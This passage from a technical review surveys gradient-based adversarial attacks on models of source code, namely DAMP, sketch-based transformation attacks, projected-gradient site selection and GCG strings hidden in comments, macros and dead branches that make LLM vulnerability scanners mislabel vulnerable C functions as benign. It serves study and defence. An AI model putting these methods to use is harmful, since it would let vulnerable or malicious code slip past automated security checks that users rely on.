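Other names lead code2vec to different predictions for the same method. With `mstyleids`, it predicts "get" with a probability of 99.99 per cent, and with `possiblematches` it predicts "indexOf" with 86.99 per cent. Some of the names are plausibly related to the prediction. To make code2vec predict "sort" for a method that counts matching strings, DAMP renamed its list to `orderedlist`, which might also mislead a person reading quickly. The connection between `ttypes` and "contains" is less clear.

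### Results on the graph networks

The two graph networks held up much better:

| Network and attack | CharBruteForce | DAMP |
|---|---|---|
| GGNN, non-targeted | 96.2 | 58.0 |
| GGNN, targeted | 97.8 | 69.0 |
| GNN-FiLM, non-targeted | 95.6 | 83.6 |
| GNN-FiLM, targeted | 96.2 | 87.6 |

*Robustness in per cent.*

Using the gradient makes a bigger relative difference on GGNN than on code2vec. In the non-targeted attack, random letters fooled GGNN on fewer than 4 per cent of programs, while DAMP fooled it on 42 per cent, about eleven times as many. On code2vec, DAMP's success rate was less than one and a half times that of random names.

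GGNN chose `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType` after DAMP renamed `destination` to `scsqbhj`. The renamed variable and the blank GGNN had to fill are in different methods, but the graph covers both, and Brockschmidt's software adds nodes for word fragments that several names share. The names `destination` and `DestinationType` may therefore be only a few edges apart. A second attack on the same program is consistent with this explanation. Renaming `source` to `ebwhajqa` made GGNN choose `DestinationType` where `SourceType` was correct. In both attacks, DAMP replaced a name that shared a word with the correct field with one that didn't.

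The particular letters that DAMP chose must usually matter, as well as the loss of the shared word. CharBruteForce also destroys the old name, but its targeted attacks on GGNN worked only about 2 per cent of the time.

### Why code2vec was easier to fool

Yefet and colleagues suggest that code2vec was more vulnerable than the graph networks because it has fewer layers, chooses among far more answers, and has far more parameters. They attribute the difference between GGNN and GNN-FiLM mainly to how the networks compute messages. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because the networks differ in several of these respects at once.

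The two attacks also differ in which variable they rename, though the paper doesn't list this difference. The Java attack renames a variable in the method that code2vec has to name, while the C# attack always renames a third variable, which may be in another method. Renaming such a variable would probably matter less, whatever the network. The baselines are consistent with this, since random renaming, which uses no gradient, fooled code2vec on 66 per cent of programs and the graph networks on about 4 per cent.

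A non-targeted attack on code2vec can produce any of about 200,000 wrong names, while the graph networks have at most four wrong candidates. This could well explain part of the gap. But having fewer candidates should make targeted attacks easier, and DAMP's targeted attacks succeeded less often on GGNN (31 per cent of programs) and GNN-FiLM (12 per cent) than on code2vec (39 per cent on average).

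Rabin and colleagues provide a partial test, because they trained all their networks to predict method names. On their largest data set, a neutral renaming made about 17 per cent of code2vec's correct predictions wrong, but only 5 per cent of GGNN's. Something other than the task must cause that difference. But they did not search for names that would cause errors, so GGNN's advantage might be smaller under a real attack.

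The number of parameters is probably the weakest explanation for code2vec's greater vulnerability. Code2vec has about 350 million parameters, GNN-FiLM 11.5 million and GGNN 1.6 million, yet GNN-FiLM was more robust than GGNN. Most of code2vec's parameters are in its embedding tables, and Yefet and colleagues also trained versions with far fewer variable names. Robustness to non-targeted renaming was 6.0 per cent for the original, 2.6 per cent with 100,000 names, 3.2 per cent with 50,000 and 6.6 per cent with 10,000, so removing a large share of the parameters gave almost no protection.

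The order of the results matches the number of layers, since code2vec is the shallowest network and GNN-FiLM the deepest. But extra processing does not protect a network by itself. In experiments by Rabin and colleagues, code2seq, a successor to code2vec that reads each path step by step with a recurrent network, lost about 24 per cent of its correct predictions after a neutral renaming, which is more than code2vec lost.

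GNN-FiLM can weaken a message from a renamed variable, and Yefet and colleagues suspect that it relies more on the program's structure and GGNN more on names. The task hardly requires names. When Allamanis and colleagues removed the node labels, GGNN's accuracy fell only from 85.5 to 84.3 per cent. Their GGNN also received the variables' types, which Brockschmidt left out of his, so the GGNN that DAMP attacked may have depended more on names. A network that could perform the task without names may also still learn to use them when they are available.

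More recent work also suggests structure helps. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) reports that random renaming lowered a fine-tuned language model's score for summarising code by 15.2 per cent, but only 0.3 per cent when the model also received a graph of the program.

Brockschmidt's software includes two other networks, R-GCN and GNN-MLP1, that would allow a cleaner test of whether the way messages are computed affects how often DAMP succeeds. Both run ten rounds on this task, with vectors the same size as GNN-FiLM's. R-GCN computes messages from the sending node alone, while GNN-MLP1 uses both the sending and receiving nodes. If DAMP fooled R-GCN much more often than GNN-MLP1, the number of rounds could not be the reason, and the evidence that the messages matter would be much stronger. Yefet and colleagues left such comparisons between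 graph networks to future work.

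## Choosing which places in a program to change

DAMP works on one variable chosen in advance. An attacker who may edit a program in several places also has to decide which kinds of edit to use and where to put them. Yefet and colleagues used only renaming and dead code because a tool can apply both without analysing the program in depth. In 2020, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues extended the attack to eight transformations and to sequences of them, but picked the places at random. Srikant and colleagues later used gradients to pick the places too.

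### Sequences of transformations

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues call their attacker a k-adversary, where k is the number of transformations the attacker may apply one after another. The attacker wants the sequence that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{q\in Q^k} J(\theta, q(x), y)$$

Here Q^k is the set of all sequences of k transformations, and q(x) is the program after the sequence q. Six of the eight transformations alter or add a token of the attacker's choice without touching the program's structure much, and the last two in the table restructure it:

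| Transformation | What the attacker can choose |
|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | the new name |
| Rename a parameter | the new name |
| Rename an object's field | the new name |
| Replace `True` or `False` with a comparison such as `"cat" == "cat"` | the token compared with itself |
| Insert a print statement | the printed string |
| Add a statement that never runs | a token in the condition that guards it |
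| Wrap code in a try/catch block | a token inside the block |
| Unroll a `while` loop by one step | nothing |

Not all of these changes strictly preserve the program's behaviour. Adding a print statement changes its output. Renaming a field breaks the program unless the attacker can also edit the class that defines the field. Srikant and colleagues, who reuse most of this list, assume the attacker can. Adding a try/catch block preserves behaviour only if the block rethrows any error it catches.

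The attacker applies the chosen transformations but leaves the names and strings open. The result is a program sketch. For the function `total` from the introduction, a renaming followed by a print statement gives this sketch with two holes:

```python
def total(prices):
    HOLE1 = 0
    for p in prices:
        HOLE1 += p
    print("HOLE2")
    return HOLE1
```

Sketches split the problem into a part that has a slope and a part that doesn't. There is no gradient for "insert a print statement", for the same reason that DAMP could not choose a swap of two statements. Once the print statement is there, though, its string is an ordinary token with a one-hot vector. The attack therefore goes like this:

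1. Draw k transformations at random, and a random place for each.
2. Apply them to get a sketch.
3. Put provisional tokens in the holes and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to their one-hot vectors.
4. Fill each hole with the token that the gradient ranks highest, as DAMP does for a single name.
5. Run the model on the finished program.

An attacker with enough time can sample several sketches and keep the one with the highest loss. The order of transformations can matter, because one can add code that a later one changes. For example, inserted dead code may declare a new variable, which a later step can rename.

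### Why nobody searches all the sequences

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues proved that finding the best sequence is PSPACE-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes.

A standard argument shows that searching over edits can be PSPACE-hard by using the search to simulate a computer with limited memory. The program's text serves as the computer's memory, and each transformation acts as an instruction that rewrites a small part of the text. The model gives the wrong answer only when the text represents a finished computation. Finding an adversarial sequence therefore means determining whether the computer ever finishes, which is a PSPACE-hard problem.

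The argument relies on freely chosen rewriting rules and very long sequences, so it doesn't apply directly to eight everyday transformations with k = 5. The obstacle there is the number of possible sequences. A function with ten places to edit and 10,000 possible tokens for each allows 100,000 single edits, or about 10²⁵ sequences of five.

### How much the gradient adds

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues measured what the gradient contributes by filling the holes either at random or by gradient. They tested a sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model that reads a Java method token by token and generates the method's name word by word. Renaming a local variable lowered the model's F1 score by 0.3 points with a random name and by 2.2 points with a name chosen by gradient. Wrapping code in try/catch lowered it by 2.5 points with the hole filled at random and by 9.4 points with the hole filled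 by gradient.

Choosing the token with the gradient rather than at random made renaming about seven times as damaging and adding a try/catch block nearly four times as damaging. The kind of edit mattered just as much, since a try/catch block with a random token did slightly more harm than a renaming with a gradient-chosen one. One likely reason is that a try/catch block can be added to any method, while some methods have no local variable to rename.

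Srikant and colleagues nevertheless left out try/catch and loop unrolling because they found that both had a "negligible effect". They don't discuss why their result for try/catch was so different. Their comparison with the earlier attack is still fair, because both attacks could use the same six transformations, but the success rates may understate what an attacker could do with all eight.

### One vector for places and one table for names

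Srikant and colleagues list every place where a transformation could apply and call it a site. They then ask two questions, namely which sites to edit (site selection) and which token to put there (site perturbation). A vector z answers the question about places, with z_i = 1 if the attacker edits site i and 0 if not. A table u has one row per site, and the row u_i is the one-hot vector of the new token there. If P_i is the one-hot vector of the original token, the perturbed program is

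$$P'_i = (1-z_i)\,P_i + z_i\,u_i \quad\text{for every site } i$$

with the conditions

$$\sum_i z_i \le k,\qquad \sum_j u_{ij}=1,$$

where all entries are 0 or 1. An unselected site keeps its old token and a selected one gets the new token. The formula covers insertions as well, provided that every possible print statement has an entry in P that stays empty unless z selects it.

Srikant and colleagues mark every occurrence of a renamed variable in z, so renaming `result` in `total` would put three 1s in z and exceed the limit when k = 1. The formula works only if each variable counts as one site, so that all its occurrences share one entry of z and one row of u. The conditions also allow two variables to get the same new name, which could change what the program does. In their attack on code search, Wang and colleagues prevent this by explicitly requiring different identifiers to get different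 new names.

The attacker looks for the z and u that minimize the attack loss ℓ. For a non-targeted attack, ℓ is the negative of the ordinary loss, so a low value means a badly wrong answer.

### Half-selected sites

Slopes can't be defined for z and u if they can only be 0 or 1, so Srikant and colleagues allow any value from 0 to 1. A site can then be 35 per cent selected, and its new token can be 8 per cent `index` and 92 per cent `queue`. DAMP also needs such mixtures to define a slope, but it turns the result back into a real name after each step. Srikant and colleagues' attack keeps the mixtures through many steps and converts them into a program only at the end.

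The slopes show how the two choices depend on each other. If G_i is the gradient of ℓ with respect to the mixture at site i, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = (u_i-P_i)\cdot G_i,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = z_i\,G_i$$

The slope for z_i is the estimated change in the loss from replacing the old token with the current mixture of new ones, so it depends on the names being considered at that site. The slope for u_i contains the factor z_i, so the names at a site don't change when z_i = 0. A promising site can therefore be dropped early because its names are still poor, and they can't improve while z_i stays at 0.

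### Projected gradient descent

A gradient step can produce impossible values, such as a site that is 140 per cent selected. Projected gradient descent therefore follows each step with a projection, which moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the conditions, where distance is measured by the sum of squared differences.

Take the names at one site. Suppose the gradient step has produced the numbers a_1, a_2 and so on, and the attacker needs the nearest u_1, u_2 and so on that are not negative and add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the sum, the quantity to minimise is

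$$\tfrac12\sum_j (u_j-a_j)^2+\mu\Big(\sum_j u_j-1\Big)$$

Each u_j appears in its own term, and the slope of that term is zero at u_j = a_j − μ. If this is negative, the best permitted value is 0. Hence

$$u_j=\max(a_j-\mu,\,0),\quad\text{with } \mu \text{ such that } \sum_j u_j=1$$

This step subtracts the same amount from every entry and replaces negative results with 0, with the amount chosen so that the entries add up to 1. No upper limit is needed, because non-negative numbers that add up to 1 cannot exceed 1.

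The sites do need one, because k can be larger than 1. On the other hand, their sum only has to stay at or below k. Write clip(x) for x cut off at 0 and 1. The projection is then

$$z_i=\operatorname{clip}(a_i-\tau)$$

with τ = 0 if the clipped entries already add up to k or less. Otherwise τ is the positive number that makes them add up to exactly k.

These two formulas appear to be swapped in the appendix of Srikant and colleagues' paper. As printed, the entries of z must add up to exactly 1, and each row of u may add up to as much as k. With k = 5, the attacker could then select only one site's worth of edits but could put up to five tokens' worth of names in a single hole. The proof below the formulas uses the right conditions for z and u, so this is probably a slip in the write-up. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which the appendix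 cites, proves the version with clip and k for an attack that selects which edges of a graph to add or remove. For tokens, *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) requires each row to add up to 1 and notes that this projection tends to set many entries to exactly 0.

The attacker can easily find μ or τ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, because the total falls as the subtracted amount rises. Xu and colleagues start with the interval from the smallest entry minus 1 to the largest entry. For entries of 1.4, 1.1 and 0.6, that interval is 1.8 wide, and eleven halvings locate τ to within 0.001.

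### An example with three sites

Suppose the attacker may rename one of the three variables in `total`, so k = 1, and can use only the names `index` and `queue`. The numbers below are invented estimates of how much each full replacement would change the attack loss. To keep the example short, assume they stay the same throughout.

| Site | `index` | `queue` |
|---|---|---|
| `prices` | −1.0 | −1.2 |
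| `result` | +0.4 | −2.0 |
| `p` | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The best edit is to rename `result` to `queue`. A reader can find this by comparing the six possibilities, but the method has to find it by following gradients. Each site starts with z_i = 0.3 and an equal mixture of the two names, and the step size is 1.

The average changes are −1.1 for `prices`, −0.8 for `result` and −0.3 for `p`. A step in the opposite direction gives (1.4, 1.1, 0.6). These values add up to far more than 1, so we subtract τ = 0.75 from each and clip, which leaves z = (0.65, 0.35, 0). `prices` now has the largest value because `index` is a bad replacement for `result` and weakens its average change.

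The attack then updates the names. For `result`, the slopes are 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 and 0.35 × (−2.0) = −0.7. The step changes (0.5, 0.5) to (0.36, 1.2), and subtracting μ = 0.28 gives (0.08, 0.92), so the mixture is almost entirely `queue`. The mixture for `prices` only moves to (0.435, 0.565) because its two names are about equally good. The mixture for `p` doesn't change because the entry for `p` in z is 0.

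| | z for `prices` | z for `result` | z for `p` | Share of `queue` at `result` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Round 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Round 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second round, the estimate for `result` improves to −1.81, which is now better than the −1.11 for `prices`. An attacker who chose a site after the first step would have picked `prices` and got at most −1.2.

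This example uses alternating optimisation, which updates z with the names held still and then updates the names with the new z. Srikant and colleagues also tried joint optimisation, which computes both updates from the old values. One round of alternating optimisation takes about twice as much computation because it needs a second gradient. But in their experiments, alternating optimisation reached its best result after three rounds, while joint optimisation took nearly ten. They suggest that joint optimisation gets stuck more easily in a mediocre solution.

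### Back to a real program

If the search stops after round 2, z is (0.30, 0.70, 0), which the attacker must still convert into a choice of sites. Srikant and colleagues treat the entries as probabilities and draw sites at random. In the version Xu and colleagues describe for graphs, the attacker makes several draws, discards any that exceed the limit, and keeps the one with the lowest attack loss. A single draw selects only `result` about 49 per cent of the time, only `prices` about 9 per cent, neither about 21 per cent, and both about 21 per cent, which exceeds the limit of k = 1. Several draws will therefore very probably include the good choice, `result` alone.

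To choose the names, the attacker should draw one token from each row. Srikant and colleagues' wording reads as if every token gets its own yes-or-no draw, which could give a variable two names or none.

### Smoothing the loss

To smooth the jagged loss, Srikant and colleagues average it over small random shifts of u:

$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(z,u)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(z,\;u+\sigma\xi)\big]$$

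Here ξ is a random vector of length at most 1, and σ is 0.01. Averaging flattens bumps narrower than the shifts and keeps the general direction of the slope. The full method can also shift z, but most of the benefit came from shifting u, so z was left unshifted to save time.

The paper's smoothing approximation, as printed, adds the losses from ten random shifts without dividing by ten. If the code did the same, every gradient was about ten times as large, which has the same effect as a larger step size. Part of the gain from smoothing could then come from the larger steps. Testing a larger step size without smoothing would show whether it does.

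In one example, the attack changed the model's prediction only when it used smoothing. The target was a short Python method called `__call__`, which takes a list of arguments named `a` and sets attributes on an object. The earlier attack renamed a loop variable from `key` to `save`, but the model still predicted "call". With gradient-based site selection, the attack renamed the argument list from `a` to `copies`, which also failed. With smoothing, it renamed `a` to `datetime`, and the model predicted "create".

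### Results for chosen sites

Srikant and colleagues attacked a seq2seq model on 2,800 Python and 2,300 Java functions whose names it had predicted perfectly. The earlier attack in the table, by Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, picks sites at random and uses gradients to choose the tokens.

| Attack | Python, k = 1 | Python, k = 5 | Java, k = 1 | Java, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | 19.9 | 37.5 | 22.9 | 33.2 |
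| Joint | 23.3 | 42.0 | 23.3 | 33.7 |
| Alternating | 23.2 | 43.5 | 26.0 | 33.4 |
| Joint, smoothed | 24.0 | 48.7 | 26.7 | 38.3 |
| Alternating, smoothed | 30.3 | 51.7 | 29.1 | 40.5 |

*Attack success rate in per cent of output tokens.*

These figures are based on token counts, so they can't be compared with the shares of programs that DAMP fooled. The paper's abstract reports a 52 per cent improvement over the earlier attack, which is the relative gain on Python with one site, from 19.9 to 30.3 per cent. The relative gain is 38 per cent on Python with five sites, 27 per cent on Java with one site, and 22 per cent on Java with five.

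Choosing the sites accounts for a surprisingly small part of the gain. On Python with k = 1, alternating optimisation without smoothing adds about 3 points, and smoothing adds another 7. On Java with k = 5, choosing the sites without smoothing adds almost nothing, perhaps because five random picks in a short method already cover many of the useful sites. Srikant and colleagues did not try random sites with a smoothed loss, so it is unknown how well the earlier attack would have done with smoothing.

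More sites help the attacker, but with diminishing returns. The strongest attack on Python succeeded about 50 per cent of the time with five sites and 60 per cent with twenty. With several sites, it also didn't depend on print statements, the edit that most plainly changes a program's behaviour. In a test with a model trained without them, the attack's success rate with one site was 26.5 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the original. With five sites, the rates were 51.2 and 51.7 per cent.

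When Srikant and colleagues chose both the sites and the tokens at random, the success rate was exactly 0.00 per cent on both data sets. This looks odd because random tokens lowered the F1 score a little in the earlier experiments on the same type of model, and neutral renamings broke about one in six of code2vec's correct predictions in tests by Rabin and colleagues. An exact zero over thousands of functions is more likely to come from some detail of the setup than from the model being robust to random edits.

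### Ranking tokens by importance

Researchers have since tried to find the right places with less computation. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 68 papers, describes a white-box attack by another team whose first author is also called Chen. The attack computes the Jacobian, a table of how quickly each output changes as each input changes, and uses it to rank the program's tokens by their contribution to the prediction. It then tries transformations at the most important tokens and keeps the one that works best on the model.

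According to the survey, this attack raised the success rate for summarising code by 8 per cent on average over alternating optimisation with smoothing. It is unclear whether this means 8 percentage points or 8 per cent of the earlier rate. A rate of 30 per cent would rise to 38 per cent on the first reading and to about 32 per cent on the second. The survey is also wrong that Srikant and colleagues tested code2seq, which they left to future work, so its second-hand figures call for some caution.

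Ranking existing tokens saves effort because it doesn't require a candidate name for every site. However, the most important token may not be the most vulnerable. In the three-site example, the attacker gains most at `result` because `queue` is a very effective name there, and no measurement of `result` alone would reveal that. This attack partly compensates by trying several transformations on the real model.

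*AACEGEN Attention Guided Adversarial Code Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2024) bases its ranking on attention instead, the weights that set how much each token draws on the others in many newer models. It aims to find an adversarial program with fewer runs of the model and more natural-looking code. An attacker can search over something like z even without gradients. *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* represents variants of a program as bit strings and uses the results of failed attempts to predict which variant to try next.

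### Taking features from other programs

*Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code* (Gao and Wang, 2023) presents an attack that inserts material from other programs. The survey calls it DaK and describes three parts. The Destroyer transforms the program to weaken the features that support the right answer. The Finder collects programs for which the model already gives the answer the attacker wants and identifies the features that drive that prediction. The Merger then adds the strongest of those features to the program under attack. For example, to make the model label a sorting method "contains", an attacker would study methods that already get that label and insert the features responsible for it into the sorting method.

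This can work if predictions depend on a few small features, and there is evidence that they do. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021), which shares two authors with the attack paper, separated the features that determine a model's prediction from the rest of each program. For code2vec, GGNN, CodeBERT and one other network, these features were simple pieces of syntax or just identifier names. Finding them took less than twenty seconds per program on average.

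Gao and Wang report that their attack is significantly more effective than the best earlier attacks, with or without defences. The survey lists those earlier attacks as DAMP and Imitator, a search-based attack on models that identify a program's author, and the targets as code2vec, GGNN and CodeBERT. It doesn't mention a comparison with Srikant and colleagues' method, so these results don't show whether transplanting features works better than choosing sites by gradient.

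DaK's advantage over DAMP is also hard to interpret. DAMP changes only one variable name, while DaK can transform existing code and add new features. The survey classes DaK as a black-box attack, so if it does better with a similar amount of editing, the choice of what to insert would matter more than access to gradients. If it does better because it changes much more of the program, the result mainly confirms what Srikant and colleagues found when they raised k from one to five.

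## Gradient attacks on language models that detect vulnerabilities

The networks fooled using DAMP represent a variable name by looking it up in a list or combining its letters, and they pick an answer from a fixed set. A large language model splits many names into pieces, writes its answer as text, and is so big that even one gradient takes a lot of computation. DAMP's estimate still works on such a model, but the attacker needs a different search method to use it.

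### Names in pieces, answers in words

A language model's vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of tokens. A common name such as `index` may be a single token, while `scsqbhj` is split into several. Renaming a variable therefore replaces one sequence of tokens with another wherever the variable occurs. As with names built from letters, there are too many possible sequences to score one by one, but the gradient has only one entry for each vocabulary token at each position.

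The old and new names can also differ in length. If the new name has more tokens, DAMP's estimate has no old embedding to subtract at the extra positions, and every token after the name shifts to a later position. Sun and colleagues' attack on vulnerability scanners avoids this by starting from a fixed-length placeholder and changing it token by token.

Converting the tokens to text and back can also change them. An attacker might choose the fragments `coun` and `ter`, but the tokenizer may encode the resulting `counter` as one token with its own embedding. The loss the attacker computed is then for a sequence the model never receives.

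The detectors in this study answer with a short structured text that contains a label and the name of the suspicious variable. The attacker only needs to compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible labels, not control the whole text.

Computing a gradient normally requires a backward pass through the network after the forward pass. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the backward pass by using a simple linear formula to predict the gradient from numbers inside the network. On a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised the number of prompts perturbed per second from 5.1 to 60.5. The share of successful attacks fell from 12.6 to 6.8 per cent, but successes per second rose more than sixfold. Part of the gain came from running only some of the network's layers. The method also changes embeddings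 directly, which an attacker who has to submit source code can't do.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), where they used it to get chat models to comply with requests they would normally refuse. It improves a string of fixed length like this:

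1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each position in the string.
2. For each position, shortlist the k tokens that should lower the loss most.
3. Make a batch of candidates. Each is a copy of the current string with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate to get its exact loss.
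5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and return to step 1.

GCG builds its shortlist with the same linear estimate as DAMP, but does so separately for each position in the string. If the string is one token long and GCG tests all k tokens on the shortlist, a GCG step amounts to a DAMP step with a search width of k. DAMP tested two names at a time on code2vec, while Sun and colleagues shortlist 128 tokens per position and test 256 candidates per step.

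Changing one token at a time suits the estimate, which rates each token assuming the others don't change. The random draw reduces the number of tests. A string of ten tokens, each with 128 shortlisted replacements, has 1,280 possible single changes, and testing them all at every step would take five times as long.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes a version of GCG in which the best candidate at each step replaces the current string even if its loss is higher. This can help the search escape a local minimum, but the final string may not be the best one it found.

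Sun and colleagues ran 500 steps and optimised each string on ten functions together. With their settings, that comes to about 5,000 gradients and 1.27 million tests of a candidate string on a function. A gradient takes longer to compute than a test, but there are about 250 tests per gradient, so testing must account for most of the 20 hours they needed for the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Five places for one string

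A GCG string usually looks like gibberish, and pasting it into a C function would stop the function from compiling. Sun and colleagues therefore put it only where the compiler accepts or ignores it:

- **Renaming:** the string becomes the new name of the variable that the detector itself singled out, or of the most frequent local name if it singled out none.
- **Comment:** the string goes into a header comment above the function.
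- **Macro:** the string forms part of the name of an unused macro, an abbreviation that the preprocessor would expand before compilation.
- **`#ifdef`:** the string sits in a block that the preprocessor removes unless somebody switches on debugging.
- **Dead branch:** the string sits inside an `if (0)` block, which never runs, at the end of the function.

They group macros and `#ifdef` blocks together as preprocessor text, which gives four kinds of place and five variants of the attack.

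DAMP looks for a new name for each program. Sun and colleagues look for one universal string per variant that works on vulnerable functions in general. For a function x and a string σ, let x_σ be the function with the string in place. They maximise the average log-odds of the wrong label over ten functions:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x}\big[\log p(\text{benign}\mid x_\sigma)-\log p(\text{vulnerable}\mid x_\sigma)\big]$$

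If the model gives "vulnerable" a probability of 0.9 and "benign" 0.1, the log-odds of "benign" are about −2.2. When the log-odds for a vulnerable function are above zero, the model gives the wrong label the higher probability. The average log-odds across functions can be positive even if the model still classifies most of them correctly, since one function at +20 outweighs nine at −1. Optimising for all ten functions from the start is hard, so the search begins with one and adds another at each step.

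The attack then inserts the finished string unchanged into every function that the detector had flagged. The test set has 5,000 unique vulnerable C and C++ functions of at most 4,096 tokens each, taken from three public collections. An attack counts as successful only if the detector returns a well-formed answer with the label "benign". Refusals and malformed answers, which were very rare, count as failures.

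### How many detections survived

Sun and colleagues propose a measure called complete resistance, which is the share of a model's detections that survive all five variants. The remaining share is the combined success rate of an attacker who tries each variant in turn. Complete resistance cannot rise as researchers add more variants, so it measures resistance only to these five edits.

The strings for the transfer attacks come from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open surrogate model. For the direct attacks, Sun and colleagues optimised the strings on the target itself.

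| Model | Attack | Vulnerable functions detected | Harmless functions flagged | Combined success | Complete resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | transfer | 31.0 | 16.8 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | direct | 31.0 | 16.8 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| CodeAstra | transfer | 69.1 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 |
| CodeAstra | direct | 69.1 | 70.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| StarCoder2 15B | transfer | 99.0 | not reported | 87.7 | 12.3 |
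| StarCoder2 15B | direct | 99.0 | not reported | 90.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | transfer | 22.4 | 11.0 | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | transfer | 46.0 | 36.2 | 87.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | transfer | 73.6 | 54.4 | 44.0 | 56.0 |

*Per cent. The two columns on detected and flagged functions give rates before the attack.*

CodeAstra, a version of Mistral 7B trained to find vulnerabilities, flagged 3,454 (69 per cent) of the 5,000 vulnerable functions, and the direct attack reversed all but four of those detections. But CodeAstra also flagged 70 per cent of 500 harmless functions, so on this evidence it could hardly tell the two apart even before the attack. StarCoder2 flagged nearly every vulnerable function, but that result is hard to interpret without the missing figure for how many harmless functions it flagged. The attack clearly controls the labels these models produce, but it is less clear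 how much protection users lose when the labels were already so unreliable.

GPT-5-mini, a model from August 2025, detected more vulnerabilities than GPT-4o and kept more than half of its detections under attack, but its false alarm rate would make it exhausting to use as a scanner. The five attack variants each succeeded on 11 to 28 per cent of its detections, and together on 44 per cent. If their successes were independent, the combined rate would be about 66 per cent, so some functions must be easy to disguise in several ways, while none of the five works on others.

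Sun and colleagues also tested the attack on 500 harmless functions and found that it never changed a model's label from "benign" to "vulnerable". They took this as a sign that the attack specifically hides vulnerabilities. But a string that pushes every function towards "benign" would pass the same test, so the result is no evidence either way. It would have been more interesting to know whether the strings also remove false alarms.

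### Which places worked

| Model | Attack | Renaming | Comment | `#ifdef` | Macro | Dead branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | transfer | 34.7 | 64.5 | 99.0 | 96.3 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | direct | 43.5 | 42.0 | 99.0 | 65.5 | 86.7 |
| CodeAstra | transfer | 4.7 | 78.6 | 42.6 | 75.5 | 72.1 |
| CodeAstra | direct | 85.4 | 63.1 | 16.6 | 98.9 | 97.5 |
| StarCoder2 15B | transfer | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 86.8 | 1.6 |
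| StarCoder2 15B | direct | 16.3 | 69.6 | 5.5 | 85.3 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | transfer | 26.9 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | transfer | 31.1 | 65.5 | 71.6 | 42.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | transfer | 10.6 | 18.3 | 28.1 | 21.6 | 17.6 |

*Attack success rate in per cent of the detections.*

Renaming, the main edit in earlier work, is one of the weaker attacks here. Changing text that never reaches the compiled program often works better, although a scanner that parsed C correctly would ignore that text. When Sun and colleagues deleted comments and preprocessor lines from unaltered code, Llama found 8.6 per cent more of the vulnerable functions, so ordinary comments were already influencing its answers.

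A direct attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack, because the attacker could start from the transferred string. But the direct strings did much worse than the transferred ones on Llama's comments and macros and on CodeAstra's `#ifdef` blocks. In those cases GCG failed to find strings as good as the transferred ones, so the rates for direct attacks are not upper limits.

Sun and colleagues suggest that attacks are harder to optimise in some parts of the code than in others. The loss on their surrogate model fell steadily from 2.89 to about 1.3 for renaming, but stayed between 4.62 and 4.75 for comments. Comment strings from the same surrogate still fooled Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 91.5 per cent of its detections, so a search can produce a very effective string even when the loss barely falls.

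The standard positions weren't always the best either. Moving the comment from above the function to below it raised the direct attack's success rate from 42.0 to 74.9 per cent on Llama, and from 63.1 to 85.2 per cent on CodeAstra. The attack worked less well with the comment in the middle of the code.

The choice of surrogate mattered a lot for renaming, but access to the target's weights mattered far more. Names optimised on the versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fooled the 32-billion version on 6 to 7 per cent of its detections, and names from the 14-billion version did so on 26.9 per cent. Optimising on the 32-billion version itself raised this to 92.6 per cent. On GPT-5-mini, names optimised on the 32-billion version did only slightly better, at 13.4 per cent compared with 10.6.

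### What the optimisation adds

Sun and colleagues also inserted random tokens of the same total length into the comment, to test whether any strange text could disrupt a detector. The random tokens worked on 13.2 per cent of detections, compared with 91.5 per cent for the optimised string, so the gradient search evidently accounted for most of the attack's success in comments.

The paper reports no random-string test for macros, `#ifdef` blocks or dead branches, where the fixed text around the string already contains words such as "safe" or "benign". Those words may account for most of the macro attack's effect on StarCoder2. Its macro results were nearly the same whether the string came from the surrogate or from StarCoder2 itself, but the surrogate's strings had almost no effect on it in any other place. Testing a random string in the same macro would show whether the surrounding words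 were responsible.

Variable names optimised on one model may also be little better than random ones when transferred to another. Random renaming fooled the models on 7 to 30 per cent of their detections, and transferred names did so on 1 to 35 per cent. The direct attacks on CodeAstra and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B succeeded far more often, at 85.4 and 92.6 per cent.

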